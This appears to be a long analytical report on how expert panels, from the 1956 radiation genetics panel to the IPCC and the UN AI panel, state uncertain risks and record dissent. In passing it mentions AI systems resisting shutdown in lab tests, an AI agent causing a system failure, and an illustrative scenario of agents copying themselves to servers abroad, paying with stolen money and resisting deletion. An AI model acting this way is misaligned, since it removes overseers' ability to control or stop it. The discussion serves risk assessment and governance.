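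Measuring the bias properly would require a list of all the predictions, including those that turned out right or too high, because a researcher who starts from known underestimates will find many of them. The evidence is also less independent than it may seem, because Oppenheimer co-wrote the 2007 criticism, the 2013 paper and the 2019 elicitation.

Some climate scientists understated risk, but it doesn't follow that AI experts do too. Ressa described the July report as a floor, which suggests that drafting by consensus pulled the text towards caution. Narayanan and Kapoor gave reasons to think that individual estimates are too high, such as worried people being more likely to become forecasters. Both effects could exist, and nobody knows how large either is. A panel therefore has no basis for adjusting its figures to correct for understatement or alarmism.

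The panel can say whether it tried harder to avoid false alarms or missed dangers. Mastrandrea and colleagues pointed out that authors can word a finding to minimise either one, and that the choice affects what information readers get. A panel that reports only what nearly every member accepts is minimising false alarms, perhaps without noticing.

### Phrases that are true of almost anything

"Larger values cannot be excluded" and the UN AI panel's "no scientific guarantees" don't indicate how likely an outcome is. Strictly, scientists can rule out an event only if its probability is zero, and they can almost never show that about the future. They can't rule out that a well-maintained bridge will collapse tomorrow, or guarantee that a common painkiller won't harm the next person who takes it. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion and someone who puts it at 90%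 can both agree that it "cannot be ruled out".

One way to test such a sentence is to check whether its reverse is also true. If it is, readers learn very little about the risk from either version. For example, there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, or that they will disobey them. Similarly, no one can rule out that AI will cause a serious disaster, or that it never will.

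When a panel says that an extreme outcome "cannot be ruled out", readers assume it has a reason to mention the danger, but they have to guess how strong that reason is. One minister may take the phrase as a polite dismissal, and another as a warning.

A bound can give the phrase a more definite meaning. A sceptic can dispute the claim that "the evidence does not justify a probability below 1%", and someone who believes the risk is one in a billion could not endorse it. It also helps to give a reason, as the UN AI panel partly did in July by mentioning the systems that had resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. Readers would have learned more if the panel had also stated in the same passage how often this happened, how hard the testers had tried to provoke it, and whether any known method prevents it.

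### Five formats for loss of control

Suppose the ten estimates from the earlier example are for a specific form of loss of control in which, before 2050, AI agents keep running for at least a year while their developer and at least one government try to shut them down. The panel could describe this risk in several ways.

| Format | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Range | Members' estimates run from 0.01% to 50%. |
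| Bound | The probability is at most 20%, because the agents would need a supply of computing power that they are unlikely to obtain. |
| Conditional statement | If agents can copy themselves to computers around the world, their developer will probably be unable to stop them all. |
| Scenario without a probability | Agents copy themselves to rented servers in thirty countries, pay the bills with stolen money and replace any copies that people delete. |
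| Count | Nine of ten members put the probability at 0.1% or more, six at 1% or more, and three at 10% or more. |

The range of 0.01% to 50% is accurate, but two people's estimates determine it, and adding more members can only leave it unchanged or widen it. Dropping the two highest and two lowest estimates would give a range of 0.1% to 10%, which looks more useful, but it would repeat the mistake of 2007 because the two highest estimates account for most of the average risk.

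A range works better for a quantity than for an event that either happens or doesn't. The panel could ask each member to estimate the longest time any AI agent will keep running against its developer's wishes before 2035. A member might give a median of two days and a 5% chance of more than three months. That answer resembles a sea-level projection, and the panel could check whether it was reasonable as incidents occurred. The panel would still have to explain how a three-month loss of control relates to a permanent one.

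Bounds are useful if the panel can justify them, but the safety record so far supports only very weak ones. If the annual risk is a constant p, the probability of ten years without an event is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. Ten years without an event would rule out only annual risks above about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering this bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without an event.

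The panel can derive a tighter bound from the fact that an event can't be more probable than any step it requires. If members agree that the agents would need their own supply of computing power, and that they have at most a 20% chance of getting one before 2050, the whole event can't be more than 20% likely. The two members who answered 25% and 50% would have to argue either that the step is unnecessary or that it is more than 20% likely. A government would then know what the dispute is about. The panel shouldn't present the bound as a finding while those two members still reject it.

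A conditional statement lets the panel say firmly what would follow from an event while admitting that it doesn't know how likely the event is. Members who disagree about whether agents will be able to copy themselves widely may still agree on what would happen if they could. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommended judging cause and effect separately in this way when an outcome is severe and its cause is uncertain. If the condition has a 20% chance of being met, and the severe outcome would then follow half the time, the chance of both is 10%. A panel that published only the 50% figure could make the danger sound five times as large as it is.

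The choice of condition can also mislead. In 2007, the IPCC estimated that sea level would rise an extra 0.1 to 0.2 m if ice flow grew in proportion to temperature. This was only an illustration, but it was the only number available for the processes missing from the projections, so a reader could easily have taken it for the worst case. An AI panel could avoid this by giving estimates under at least two conditions, one of them severe, as the LEAP survey did with its slow and rapid progress scenarios.

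A scenario helps governments most when they want to test their preparations. Officials could use the one in the table, without a probability, to find out whether thirty countries could cut off rented servers on the same day and who would make the request. Bamber and colleagues also recommended that planners consider sea-level rises of more than 2 m. But a government can't use a scenario to decide how much to spend. A detailed story can also seem more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely. In the AI Impacts survey, naming loss of control as the cause doubled the median answer.

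Readers may also assume that a set of scenarios covers everything that could happen. Oppenheimer and colleagues complained that people read the IPCC's emission scenarios this way. The scenarios' designers had chosen them to represent the published literature, and researchers already knew of emission paths outside their range.

The count is the best way to report tail risks. It shows that three members see at least a 10% chance, which the word "unlikely" would hide, and that four put the chance below 1%. No member can shift it much by exaggerating, since an answer of 99% counts the same as one of 10%. For the same reason, it doesn't show the difference between the member at 10% and the one at 50%, so the full list of estimates should appear with it where there is room.

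Small details of wording matter because people tend to answer in round numbers. If the panel counted members "above" each threshold rather than "at or above" it, the counts of nine, six and three would become seven, five and two. Thresholds that people rarely choose as answers, such as 0.3%, 3% and 30%, would avoid the problem. The panel would also need to report how many members declined to answer, since the counts exclude them, and explain why the members above 10% disagree with those below 1%.

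## How minority judgments were recorded or lost

A government can learn from a count of members above and below 10% that a minority exists, but it needs the minority's written reasons to judge whether they have a good case. The panel has to decide where to print those reasons, if anywhere. In 1956 an American radiation panel published a single figure and kept its members' individual estimates in the files. In 1980 an American committee printed two dissents in its report. A British committee that had deliberately recruited opponents of the official view finished its work in 2004, and two of those opponents published their own report.

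### Nine estimates in 1956, six in print

In 1955 the US National Academy of Sciences convened several panels to study the biological effects of atomic radiation. Its genetics panel had 17 members, most of them geneticists. The best known was Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, chaired the panel, and the foundation paid for the study.

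Weaver asked the geneticists to estimate separately how many new mutations the US population would pass on to the next generation if everyone received 10 roentgens (about 0.1 Gy) to the reproductive organs. Each was to give a most probable figure, a minimum and a maximum. Weaver hoped the answers would be close together, so that the public would have more confidence in the panel.

The panel published the result in *Science* in June 1956 and reported that six of its geneticists had considered the problem. Four of their most probable figures were very close to 5 million mutations, and the other two were within a factor of two of that number. The six put their uncertainty at about a factor of 10 in each direction, which gives a range from 500,000 to 50 million.

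Almost sixty years later the toxicologist Edward Calabrese, in *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling*, accused the panel of falsifying the research record. He had obtained transcripts of its meetings and many of the members' letters. Calabrese (2017) summarizes the charge in *LNTgate*.

| | Published in 1956 | According to Calabrese |
|---|---|---|
| Geneticists who gave estimates | 6 | 9 of 12 |
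| Geneticists who declined | No number given | 3 |
| A member's maximum divided by the minimum | About 100 | About 750 on average |

James Crow, the panel member who compiled the nine estimates, left out three. Calabrese writes that these were the three lowest, from Berwind Kaufmann, Sewall Wright and Milislav Demerec. Crow had warned Weaver in a letter that the limits on the estimates were "so wide" that readers would have no confidence in them. The panel then voted not to release the individual estimates. James Neel, one of three members who gave no figure, told Weaver that the science was too uncertain and that offering a number would violate his obligation to society as a scientist.

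Leaving out some of the geneticists was more serious than understating the uncertainty. A few very wide ranges raised the average ratio to about 750, but the median was about 312, or a factor of about 18 in each direction. A typical range around 5 million would therefore run from roughly 280,000 to 88 million. This is wider than the published range, but a reader would have drawn much the same conclusion from it. If Calabrese is right, however, half of the 12 geneticists either had a lower figure or thought the question unanswerable, and readers of the article could not have known that.

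The panel did disclose some of its doubts, calling the calculation "disappointingly vague" and writing that some geneticists did not find it a very meaningful way of looking at the problem. But readers cannot tell from "some geneticists" how many members held this view, which could be anywhere from one to eleven.

### The replies to the charge

Calabrese is not a neutral historian. He supports the hormesis model, and the US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation have funded his research on dose and response, although he says they did not fund these papers.

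His main critic, the physicist Jan Beyea, found in *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science* that the panel had suppressed no calculations and that the evidence of the time overwhelmingly favoured a linear response for genetic effects. Studies that departed from a straight line more often suggested extra harm at low doses than less harm. Beyea thinks Calabrese went wrong mainly by paying too little attention to statistics. Calabrese had earlier accused Beyea, in *LNTgate* (2016), of factual errors and of deliberately filtering the evidence.

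Ralph Cicerone, then the Academy's president, gave its reply in *Letter from Ralph J Cicerone regarding Edward Calabrese's paper*. The reply settles little because it answers a 2013 article, published before Calabrese made the charge about the missing estimates.

In 2015 Calabrese and others asked *Science* to retract the 1956 article, and the journal's editor, Marcia McNutt, refused. Her reasons are known from Calabrese's reply, published on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights as *Calabrese details reasons he is not satisfied with Science Magazine's "final" answer* (2015). McNutt apparently argued that nobody could now establish how trustworthy the article was, because its authors were dead and record-keeping in the 1950s was poor. She also pointed out that LNT now rests on many later studies.

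Calabrese has the more specific evidence about the count, since he names the nine members and dates the letters. Crow may still have had a good reason to leave out three estimates. The geneticists had no agreed method, and if three of them had in effect answered a different question, their figures did not belong in the same average. In that case, the panel should have written "nine members gave estimates, and we have left out three because they are not comparable".

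Calabrese's larger argument, that LNT is the product of fraud, fails even if everything he says about the letters is true. By his own account, all nine geneticists assumed a straight-line relationship between dose and mutations. They disagreed about how many mutations a roentgen causes, so the three missing estimates were not evidence for a threshold. The panel was also studying inherited mutations, whereas today's case for LNT mostly concerns cancer and rests on studies such as INWORKS that began decades later.

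### What the geneticists thought in private

*Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty, 2006) is more useful for understanding the panel than the quarrel about misconduct. Beatty examined how the members weighed reaching a consensus against accurately reporting how much they disagreed, and found that their concern for credibility and authority shaped the outcome. Experts can publicly endorse a position as "jointly accepted" without each of them believing it, just as a couple selling a house can jointly accept a price that neither would have chosen. The buyer doesn't need to know that, but a government reading a scientific report needs to know when the experts may not all believe the position they endorsed. The disclaimer in the UN AI panel's July report describes this kind of joint acceptance.

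The geneticists did publish one disagreement. According to *Of Epistemes and Insects*, Crow later recalled that their main dispute was over genetic load, the argument that a population eventually gets rid of each harmful mutation through someone's early death or failure to have children, so the total number of mutations measures the total harm. Many members objected that this confused human welfare with Darwinian fitness. The panel compromised by presenting both approaches. It estimated that the same 10 roentgens would produce about 5 million mutations and lead to about 50,000 children with obvious inherited defects in the first generation. The panel explained why these numbers differ a hundredfold, so readers could decide which kind of harm they cared about.

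Disagreement about how certain the panel should sound was harder to see. In memoirs quoted by Atomic Insights, Neel wrote that Wright was unhappy with Muller's certainty in the first round of meetings but did not press the point. When the panel met again in 1959, Wright asked Muller how he could be so sure of something. Muller replied, "I just know, Sewall, I just know." Wright set out his views in an essay for the panel's 1960 report, but that report received far less attention than the first, and Neel thought the essay went relatively unnoticed.

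In August 1957, Demerec privately admitted in a letter to a colleague that he had "a hard time keeping a straight face" when people talked about the "tremendous dangers of irradiation". Calabrese treats such letters as evidence that the geneticists exaggerated the danger to attract research money. Weaver had told them that he would try to get substantial new funding for genetics if they ended up with "a real case for it". A chair who helps to distribute grants should never say that to a panel. The letter also shows that a member of the panel was much less worried than its report suggested, and the public had no way of finding out.

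There was apparently no dissent to record on the straight line itself. The geneticist Ralph Singleton, who had publicly suggested that there was probably a safe level of radiation, sat on the Academy's agriculture panel instead. Beyea would reply that the geneticists agreed because the evidence was good, and that may be true. But a panel with excellent rules for recording dissent can still publish none if the people who would dissent are not on it.

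Most Americans who read the findings saw them in newspaper stories or in a "Report to the Public" that the Academy sent to every public library, rather than in the *Science* article. Calabrese and Giordano (2022), in *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, found letters from 1960 in which four members, including Muller, complained that the panel had never seen the public report before publication. An editor from *Scientific American* had written it, and Weaver had approved it in a hurry.

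The panel had written in *Science* that "practically all" detectable mutations caused by radiation were harmful. The public version stated that scientists believed mutations with observable effects were "universally harmful". Muller, who had done more than anyone to alarm people about radiation, called this an "unpardonable overstatement" and did not want to stay on a committee that might publish such things in his name. None of the four appears to have corrected it in public at the time.

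### Two dissents in BEIR III

BEIR III, a predecessor of the BEIR VII committee, split over how the risk of cancer rises with radiation dose. Its chair, the epidemiologist Edward Radford, thought the risk was proportional to the dose. The physicist Harald Rossi thought that for X-rays and gamma rays it rose with the square of the dose, which would make small doses much less dangerous. On the illustrative curves given earlier, if a million people each received 100 mSv, the resulting cancers would kill 5,000 of them under Radford's assumption and 500 under Rossi's.

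In 1979 the Academy released a version of the report that relied on the linear curve, then withdrew it after several members objected. A smaller group reworked the cancer estimates around a linear-quadratic curve, which lies between the linear and quadratic curves, and used those two to show how much higher or lower the risk might be. The final report, *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), included signed dissenting statements by Radford, who argued that the new estimates were too low, and Rossi, who argued that they were too high.

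This was a great improvement on 1956. A regulator could see the committee's preferred estimate, two alternatives, and the arguments of the people who preferred them. A cautious regulator could use the linear figures and cite the committee's chair in support. Despite the dissents, American agencies drew on the report through the 1980s.

The public embarrassment came from releasing a text before the members had settled what it should contain. The Academy had made a similar mistake with its report to the public in 1956.

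A compromise with a dissenter on each side reflects only where most members were willing to settle, but it can look more reliable than it is because readers tend to assume that the truth is somewhere in the middle. In the 1980s, researchers revised their estimates of the doses that people had received at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The next general review in the series, BEIR V (1990), used a linear curve for cancers other than leukaemia, and its risk estimates were several times higher than those of BEIR III. Radford's dissent turned out to be closer to the later view than the compromise was, and Rossi's was further away. Nobody could have known this in 1980 by counting members, but the printed statements let later readers check who had been right and why.

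### CERRIE and the missing minority report

In 2001 British ministers set up the Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE). An internal emitter is a radioactive substance that someone has breathed in or swallowed. Most evidence on radiation and cancer comes from people exposed from outside, such as the atomic bomb survivors, whose whole bodies received a fairly even dose. A speck of plutonium in the lung irradiates the few cells around it intensely and the rest hardly at all, so averaging its energy over the whole organ may give a misleading dose.

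The committee's designers tried to include dissenters, so they appointed environmental campaigners alongside scientists from universities, the nuclear industry and the National Radiological Protection Board. Two members, Chris Busby and Richard Bramhall, belonged to a campaign that considered the official risk estimates badly wrong.

In its 2004 final report, the committee accepted that estimates of risk from internal emitters could be wrong by up to a factor of ten in some cases. This was a large concession from a group that included people from the nuclear industry and the official protection board. Busby and Bramhall thought the error could be a factor of 100 or more. If a million people each received an internal dose officially estimated at 1 mSv, the usual risk of 5% per sievert would imply 50 deaths. A tenfold underestimate would mean 500 deaths, and a hundredfold underestimate 5,000.

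The dissenters wanted their case in the official report, but it did not appear there, and they published a separate minority report. The two sides explain the omission differently.

The dissenters said that government lawyers warned committee members they could be personally liable for mistakes in the report, and that the majority then excluded the minority's text. The dissenters regarded this as suppression. Michael Meacher, who had been environment minister when the committee was set up, supported them.

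The other side said the legal risk was a real reason for leaving the text out, because members could not safely put their names to a document containing claims they believed to be false. They had also discussed the dissenters' arguments in the main report and explained why most members were unconvinced.

The majority may well have been right about the science, since few specialists have accepted a general hundredfold error. Their legal worry is also understandable. But the committee could have dealt with it by printing the statement under the dissenters' names only, with a notice that nobody else endorsed it, and by taking legal advice in its first month rather than its last. The committee had recruited opponents but had no settled way of including their disagreement in its report. Readers had to find both the official report and the minority report to see the minority's full case and the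 majority's answer to it.

### Does visible dissent make a panel less convincing?

Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue that outsiders have better grounds for trusting a panel's majority position if some members dissent openly and still accept that the group heard them fairly. When the experts all agree, an outsider who cannot judge the science has to ask whether the evidence convinced them all, the organisers picked people who agreed already, or the members hid their doubts for the sake of unity. This argument runs against many scientists' assumption that governments will only listen to a panel that speaks with one voice.

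Suppose a minister thinks the evidence for a finding is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a panel that never prints dissents announces that its members agree. The panel would have announced this whether the evidence was strong or weak, so the minister should still put the chance of strong evidence at 50%.

Now suppose the panel does print dissents. When the evidence is strong, the panel has no dissenters 60% of the time and one or two dissenters 30% of the time. When the evidence is weak, the figures are 10% and 20%. A unanimous finding should raise the minister's probability that the evidence is strong from 50% to 86% (60 divided by 60 + 10). A finding with one or two dissenters should raise it from 50% to 60% (30 divided by 30 + 20). The minister therefore has more reason to trust a finding from this panel with two dissenters than one from the secretive panel with no reported dissent.

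A panel member's dissent is informative only if it is based on the evidence. If a company pays someone to object whatever the evidence, that person's objection is uninformative. A minister reading the report also has to know how the panel treats dissent. Otherwise a report with two dissents looks weaker than a report with none, and a panel that hides disagreement may get more trust than it deserves.

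Opponents of printing dissents worry mainly about false balance and manufactured doubt. If 38 members hold one view and two hold another, and each side gets a page, a hurried reader may think the panel is evenly divided. Tobacco companies manufactured doubt for decades by promoting the few scientists who questioned the link between smoking and cancer, because they could delay regulation just by keeping the argument going. A signed dissent in a UN report would be very useful to an AI company that wanted to avoid regulation, and could be equally useful to a campaign that wanted to frighten people.

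De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, accept that dissent can do this kind of damage but argue that suppressing it is a poor remedy. No reliable test separates dishonest objections from honest ones, so a panel that tries to screen out dishonest objections will also discourage honest ones. Hiding disagreement also strengthens the belief that governments should act only when scientists agree, and manufactured doubt works only on people who hold that belief. Someone who accepts that a 10% chance of disaster can justify precautions will not drop them because one expert puts the chance at 1%. Many of these disputes are also about values, such as how much safety is worth, and more scientific agreement would not resolve them.

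The 1956 panel's history supports their reply. Its members kept their estimates private partly to protect public confidence in their recommendations. Sixty years later, the concealment became an argument against LNT. One of the people who petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2015 to abandon the model also asked *Science* to retract the panel's article, saying that a retraction would help show that LNT had never had any support. If the panel had printed all nine estimates and the three refusals, its critics could still have argued legitimately about the uncertainty, but they would have had no concealment to point to.

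De Melo-Martín and Intemann are less convincing about the short term. A minister who has to decide next week may not have learned to act on uncertain advice, and a lobbyist will quote the dissent right away. False balance, though, comes mostly from how a dissent is presented. A panel can limit it by printing how many members hold each view, keeping the dissent short and putting the reply on the same page. CERRIE's dissenters published anyway, as determined dissenters usually will, so leaving a dissent out of the report often means that it appears elsewhere without a reply beside it.

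### The rule in the International AI Safety Report

The *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, another of Bengio's projects, already has a written rule for handling disagreement. The chair and the secretariat first try to reach consensus among the members of an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. If that fails, the chair decides what the report will say. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

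At least one edition has used the rule. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim report published in May 2024, has a page headed "Differing views" with two notes from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee. In one, he objects that the report's tone is excessively negative. The notes did the report no obvious harm. They also show that someone can dissent from a report on AI risk because they think it too gloomy, which is easy to forget after hearing Ressa describe the UN panel's text as a floor.

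The interim report also acknowledged disagreement in its main text, where the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". They noted that researchers debate how likely events such as a loss of control are, and attributed much of this debate to different expectations about how fast AI will improve, how society will respond to the risks and how well those responses will work. They did not say how many contributors held each view.

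The rule's main weakness is that it covers only the advisory panel. Paul Christiano and Arvind Narayanan, who hold very different views on extreme AI risk, were senior advisers to the interim report, but neither they nor the report's writers had a right to a footnote. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), describes the advisory panel's role as technical feedback only, so the people who assess the evidence have no right to dissent.

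The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) has a similar gap, because the advisory council could add dissenting footnotes but the experts drafting the report could not.

The procedures also set no length limit, ask for no evidence and do not require a reply. The rule was written for the first report's two versions and was meant to be reviewed before any others. The British government's summary of the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* procedures, on a page last updated in July 2025, still says the report can note dissenting views.

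### Rules a panel could adopt

The UN AI panel could write better rules in a page or two, because its 40 members are both its experts and its authors.

Footnotes suit small disagreements. If three members think that a sentence on laboratory tests overstates the danger, they can say so in a thirty-word footnote next to it. UNSCEAR's 1958 footnotes did this well. Members of the UN AI panel should be able to sign footnotes with a letter instead of a name, as with the individual estimates. Each footnote should still give the number of members who support it, because "some members disagree" would repeat the vagueness of 1956.

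A disagreement about the main finding needs more space. If a panel reports that most members put the chance of catastrophe below 5%, a member who puts it at 50% could submit a signed statement of up to 500 words. The statement should identify the disputed sentence, give the member's own estimate, cite the evidence for it and name something that would change the member's mind. Members with the same view should share one statement, because 40 separate ones could add up to 20,000 words that few people would read. A dissenter who needs more space can publish a longer version elsewhere and refer to it.

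The majority should have to answer a dissent in writing, at no greater length and on the facing page. It should say which evidence it rejects and why, not merely that most members disagree. BEIR III would have been more useful with such an exchange, because readers could have seen how the majority answered both Radford and Rossi. The dissenter should see the answer before publication and be able to correct any misquotation, but should not be able to reply again, or the exchange might never end. If the majority cannot write a good answer, it should reconsider its finding.

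The hardest rule to write is the threshold for including a minority view. A panel could require a minimum number of supporters, which would keep out cranks but also a lot of serious opinion. Suppose that 5% of the experts in a field hold some view, and that a panel of 40 is a random sample of them. The chance that at least one member holds the view is 87%, but the chance is 60% for at least two members and only 14% for at least four. A rule that required four supporters would therefore usually exclude the view. It would also have excluded the view of the engineer who distrusted the cable in the bridge example.

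A threshold based on content is better. The panel could accept a statement from a single member if it disputes a main finding, would change the estimate substantially (say, by a factor of ten) and cites evidence that others can examine. CERRIE's dissenters would probably have met this standard, and readers could then have judged their evidence against the majority's reply. A member who objects only to a chapter's tone would get a footnote. The co-chairs who negotiated the majority's text should not decide which statements qualify. Two outside reviewers could do so, and the panel should publish the number of statements they reject.

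Members should also disclose who pays them next to any statement they sign. Readers could then take the connection into account, though a company could still encourage a friendly scientist to dissent. The same rule should apply to whoever signs the majority's reply, because experts can also have a financial or professional interest in the consensus.

Finally, the rules have to cover every version the panel releases. Wright's essay appeared four years after the front-page stories, and the geneticists had never approved the most widely read account of the 1956 findings. A summary for ministers or a press release should therefore give the number of dissenters in the same paragraph as the finding they reject, and panel members should see the text before journalists do.

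## What governments can do to a panel's findings

Rules on dissent protect a panel's members from one another, but governments can also change what a panel reports. They edit the climate panel's summary. They don't edit the UN AI panel's reports, but they decided what it may study and who sits on it, and a few of them fund its work.

| | Climate panel (IPCC) | UNSCEAR | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
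| Who chooses the scientists | Governments nominate, an elected bureau selects | Each member state picks its delegation | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints |
| Where the money comes from | UN agencies and voluntary contributions | Mostly the UN's regular budget | Three governments and a private fund, with UN support |
| Time per report | Six to seven years | Often several years | One year |
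| Who must agree to the summary | 195 governments | The delegations | The panel's members |

### Line-by-line approval

The IPCC's authors write a full report, often of more than a thousand pages, and a draft summary of a few dozen. Experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then meet for about a week, and the chair puts the summary on a screen one sentence at a time. Any delegation can object. If delegates can't agree on a sentence, a smaller group works on it separately and brings back a new version. The chair moves on once nobody objects.

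Governments accept the full report as a whole rather than going through it this way. Acceptance means they agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced.

The IPCC's procedures require the summary to be consistent with the full report, and the report's authors attend the meeting where governments approve the summary. The authors can therefore refuse a change that contradicts the report. If they found that emissions rose, no delegation can make the summary say that emissions fell.

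But this power doesn't let the authors keep a sentence in the summary. A summary omits most of the report, so leaving out one more finding doesn't contradict it. Making a finding vaguer doesn't contradict the report either. Suppose an AI panel with the same rules drafted the sentence "three of ten members put the chance of loss of control before 2050 at 10% or more". A country with large AI companies could ask for "some members consider loss of control possible". That is consistent with the members' estimates, so the authors would have no grounds to refuse it, and readers would lose the number of members, the probability and the date.

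The IPCC also has a rule for when consensus fails. Delegations explain their differing views, and on request the panel records scientific differences in the report itself and differences about policy or procedure in the record of the meeting. The 2007 summary on reducing emissions, for example, kept a sentence about nuclear power's future share of electricity, with a footnote recording that Austria could not agree with it. But most countries have little reason to settle for a footnote, because they can often get the sentence changed by refusing to agree.

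In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) credit line-by-line approval with securing political support from all 195 governments. But they also say the process slows the work, brings political negotiation into a scientific summary, and may affect which findings the summary emphasises or softens.

### The 2014 deletions

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on mitigation, or reducing greenhouse gas emissions. The draft had figures showing emissions for four groups of countries, sorted by income. Emissions from upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China, had grown so fast that they nearly matched those of high-income countries.

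Many developing countries objected. The 1992 climate convention mainly distinguishes industrialised countries, which agreed to act first, from developing countries, which have fewer obligations. The income groups did not follow that distinction. Governments were due to conclude a new agreement in Paris at the end of the following year, and a chart showing that some developing countries now emitted about as much as rich ones could have been used to argue for giving them new obligations. The delegates could not agree on the figures, so they removed them and related text.

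The deletion removed the figures from the only part that most ministers and their advisers were likely to read. Specialists could still find them in the full report and in a longer technical summary.

Several of the report's authors discussed the deletions in *Science*. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi thought policymakers had lost useful information. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha had more sympathy for the objectors, because any way of grouping countries has political implications. Their concern was reasonable, since a chart of emissions per person or of total emissions since 1850 would have made rich countries look worse. But the delegates could have asked to add such a chart alongside the others.

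The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, described other cuts in an open letter. Delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the draft summary's text on the subject because they would approve only wording that made no government uncomfortable. Stavins suggested calling the result a summary by policymakers rather than for them, though he did not blame the delegates for defending their countries' interests.

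Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the mitigation report, and Jan Minx defended the process. The main argument for it is that approval binds governments to the findings, because a delegate who has agreed to a sentence can't easily dispute it later in a negotiation.

Approval is useful because it commits governments to the findings. The approved summary states that emissions grew faster between 2000 and 2010 than in the three decades before, and every government that went to Paris had agreed to that. But approval commits governments only to the sentences left in the summary, which contained little about which countries had caused the growth, and it may not bind a country's next government. American delegates approved the summary in 2014, and three years later a new president announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement.

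### What the UN AI panel may study

Governments have no such power over the UN AI panel's text, but they excluded military AI from its scope in advance. At a General Assembly briefing on 19 June 2026, Russia's delegate said that the panel's work should cover only non-military uses, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Bengio replied that the members had kept to this. He added that the boundary is hard to draw for cyberattacks, because the skills that make an AI system good at programming also help criminals and terrorists.

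Excluding military systems can make the risk look smaller than the panel's members think it is. Suppose they put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, and 2 of those points come from military systems, such as an AI that misreads a radar signal during a nuclear crisis. The panel could report only the remaining 3%. A minister who saw that figure without a note about the exclusion would underestimate the total by two-fifths. The panel would also have to decide how to count a catastrophe in which a civilian system gets out of control and then takes over weapons.

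Delegates at the briefing also tried to influence what the panel would emphasise. India wanted equal attention to AI's benefits and warned against focusing only on risks. South Korea wanted governance to be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven". France urged the panel's members not to be afraid to sound the alarm. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (the UN's bloc of developing countries) and China, asked whether the report would contain concrete recommendations, and Bengio said it would not.

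These were public requests, and governments are entitled to say what they want to know. But equal attention to benefits and risks is a poor instruction for a scientific panel if it means equal space, because the length of a finding doesn't reflect its importance. A panel could report a 1% chance of a catastrophe in one line and spend many pages on AI in farming.

### Who appoints the members

A government can change a panel's estimate without editing it, by influencing who sits on the panel. In the earlier example of an eleven-member panel split into two camps, replacing one member raised the median from 0.12% to 20%.

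More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN AI panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them for its 40 seats, giving "due consideration" to nominations from governments, according to the FAQ of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly could therefore accept or reject the list but not choose among the applicants. The panel has not published its members' estimates of extreme risk, so outsiders cannot tell whether the selection favoured worried or sceptical candidates.

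The Assembly had created the panel by consensus but appointed its members by recorded vote. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports a result of 117 to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not take part. The United States, which had asked for the vote, called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the initiative but was concerned that an expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest.

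Members serve in a personal capacity, but the United Nations' official list, *Panel Members*, includes people from governments and international organisations.

All 40 members' terms end in February 2029, so a government that dislikes the panel's first reports could campaign to replace everyone at once. If a third of the seats came up for appointment each year, it would have to win three campaigns to replace the whole panel.

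### Donors and employers

The panel's named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic network of eBay's co-founder Pierre Omidyar. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel had not disclosed the amounts or conditions of the donations, or separated money from help in kind. They added that this is not evidence of capture. Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, has also received money from the Omidyar Network, as its editors disclose under the article.

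In September 2026, Ahmed reported in Byline Times (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" after the investigation. At least one donor, the Omidyar Network, has such a link. It disclosed an investment in Anthropic in April 2024, according to *The Guardian's Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation. The foundation is a conservative outlet criticising a liberal funder, but a disclosed investment is easy to check.

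A conflict of interest gives a donor a reason to influence the panel, but does not show that the donor did so. The September brief can be read as evidence for or against such influence. The members chose to write about a serious failure at OpenAI, a subject that a panel trying to please the company's investors would be unlikely to choose. But Tucker and colleagues complained that the brief shifted blame from the company to its model, with phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is a system for storing software). An investor might well prefer that version. The amounts and conditions of the donations matter because the text alone can't show whether donors influenced the panel.

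Four of the panel's 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies, according to Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. CTV News reports that the members include Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft.

The European Union (2025) has a stricter standard for its scientific panel on AI, whose experts should be independent of any company that provides AI models or systems. If the UN panel adopted this standard, it would lose people who know how developers work, though those people may not be free to share what they know.

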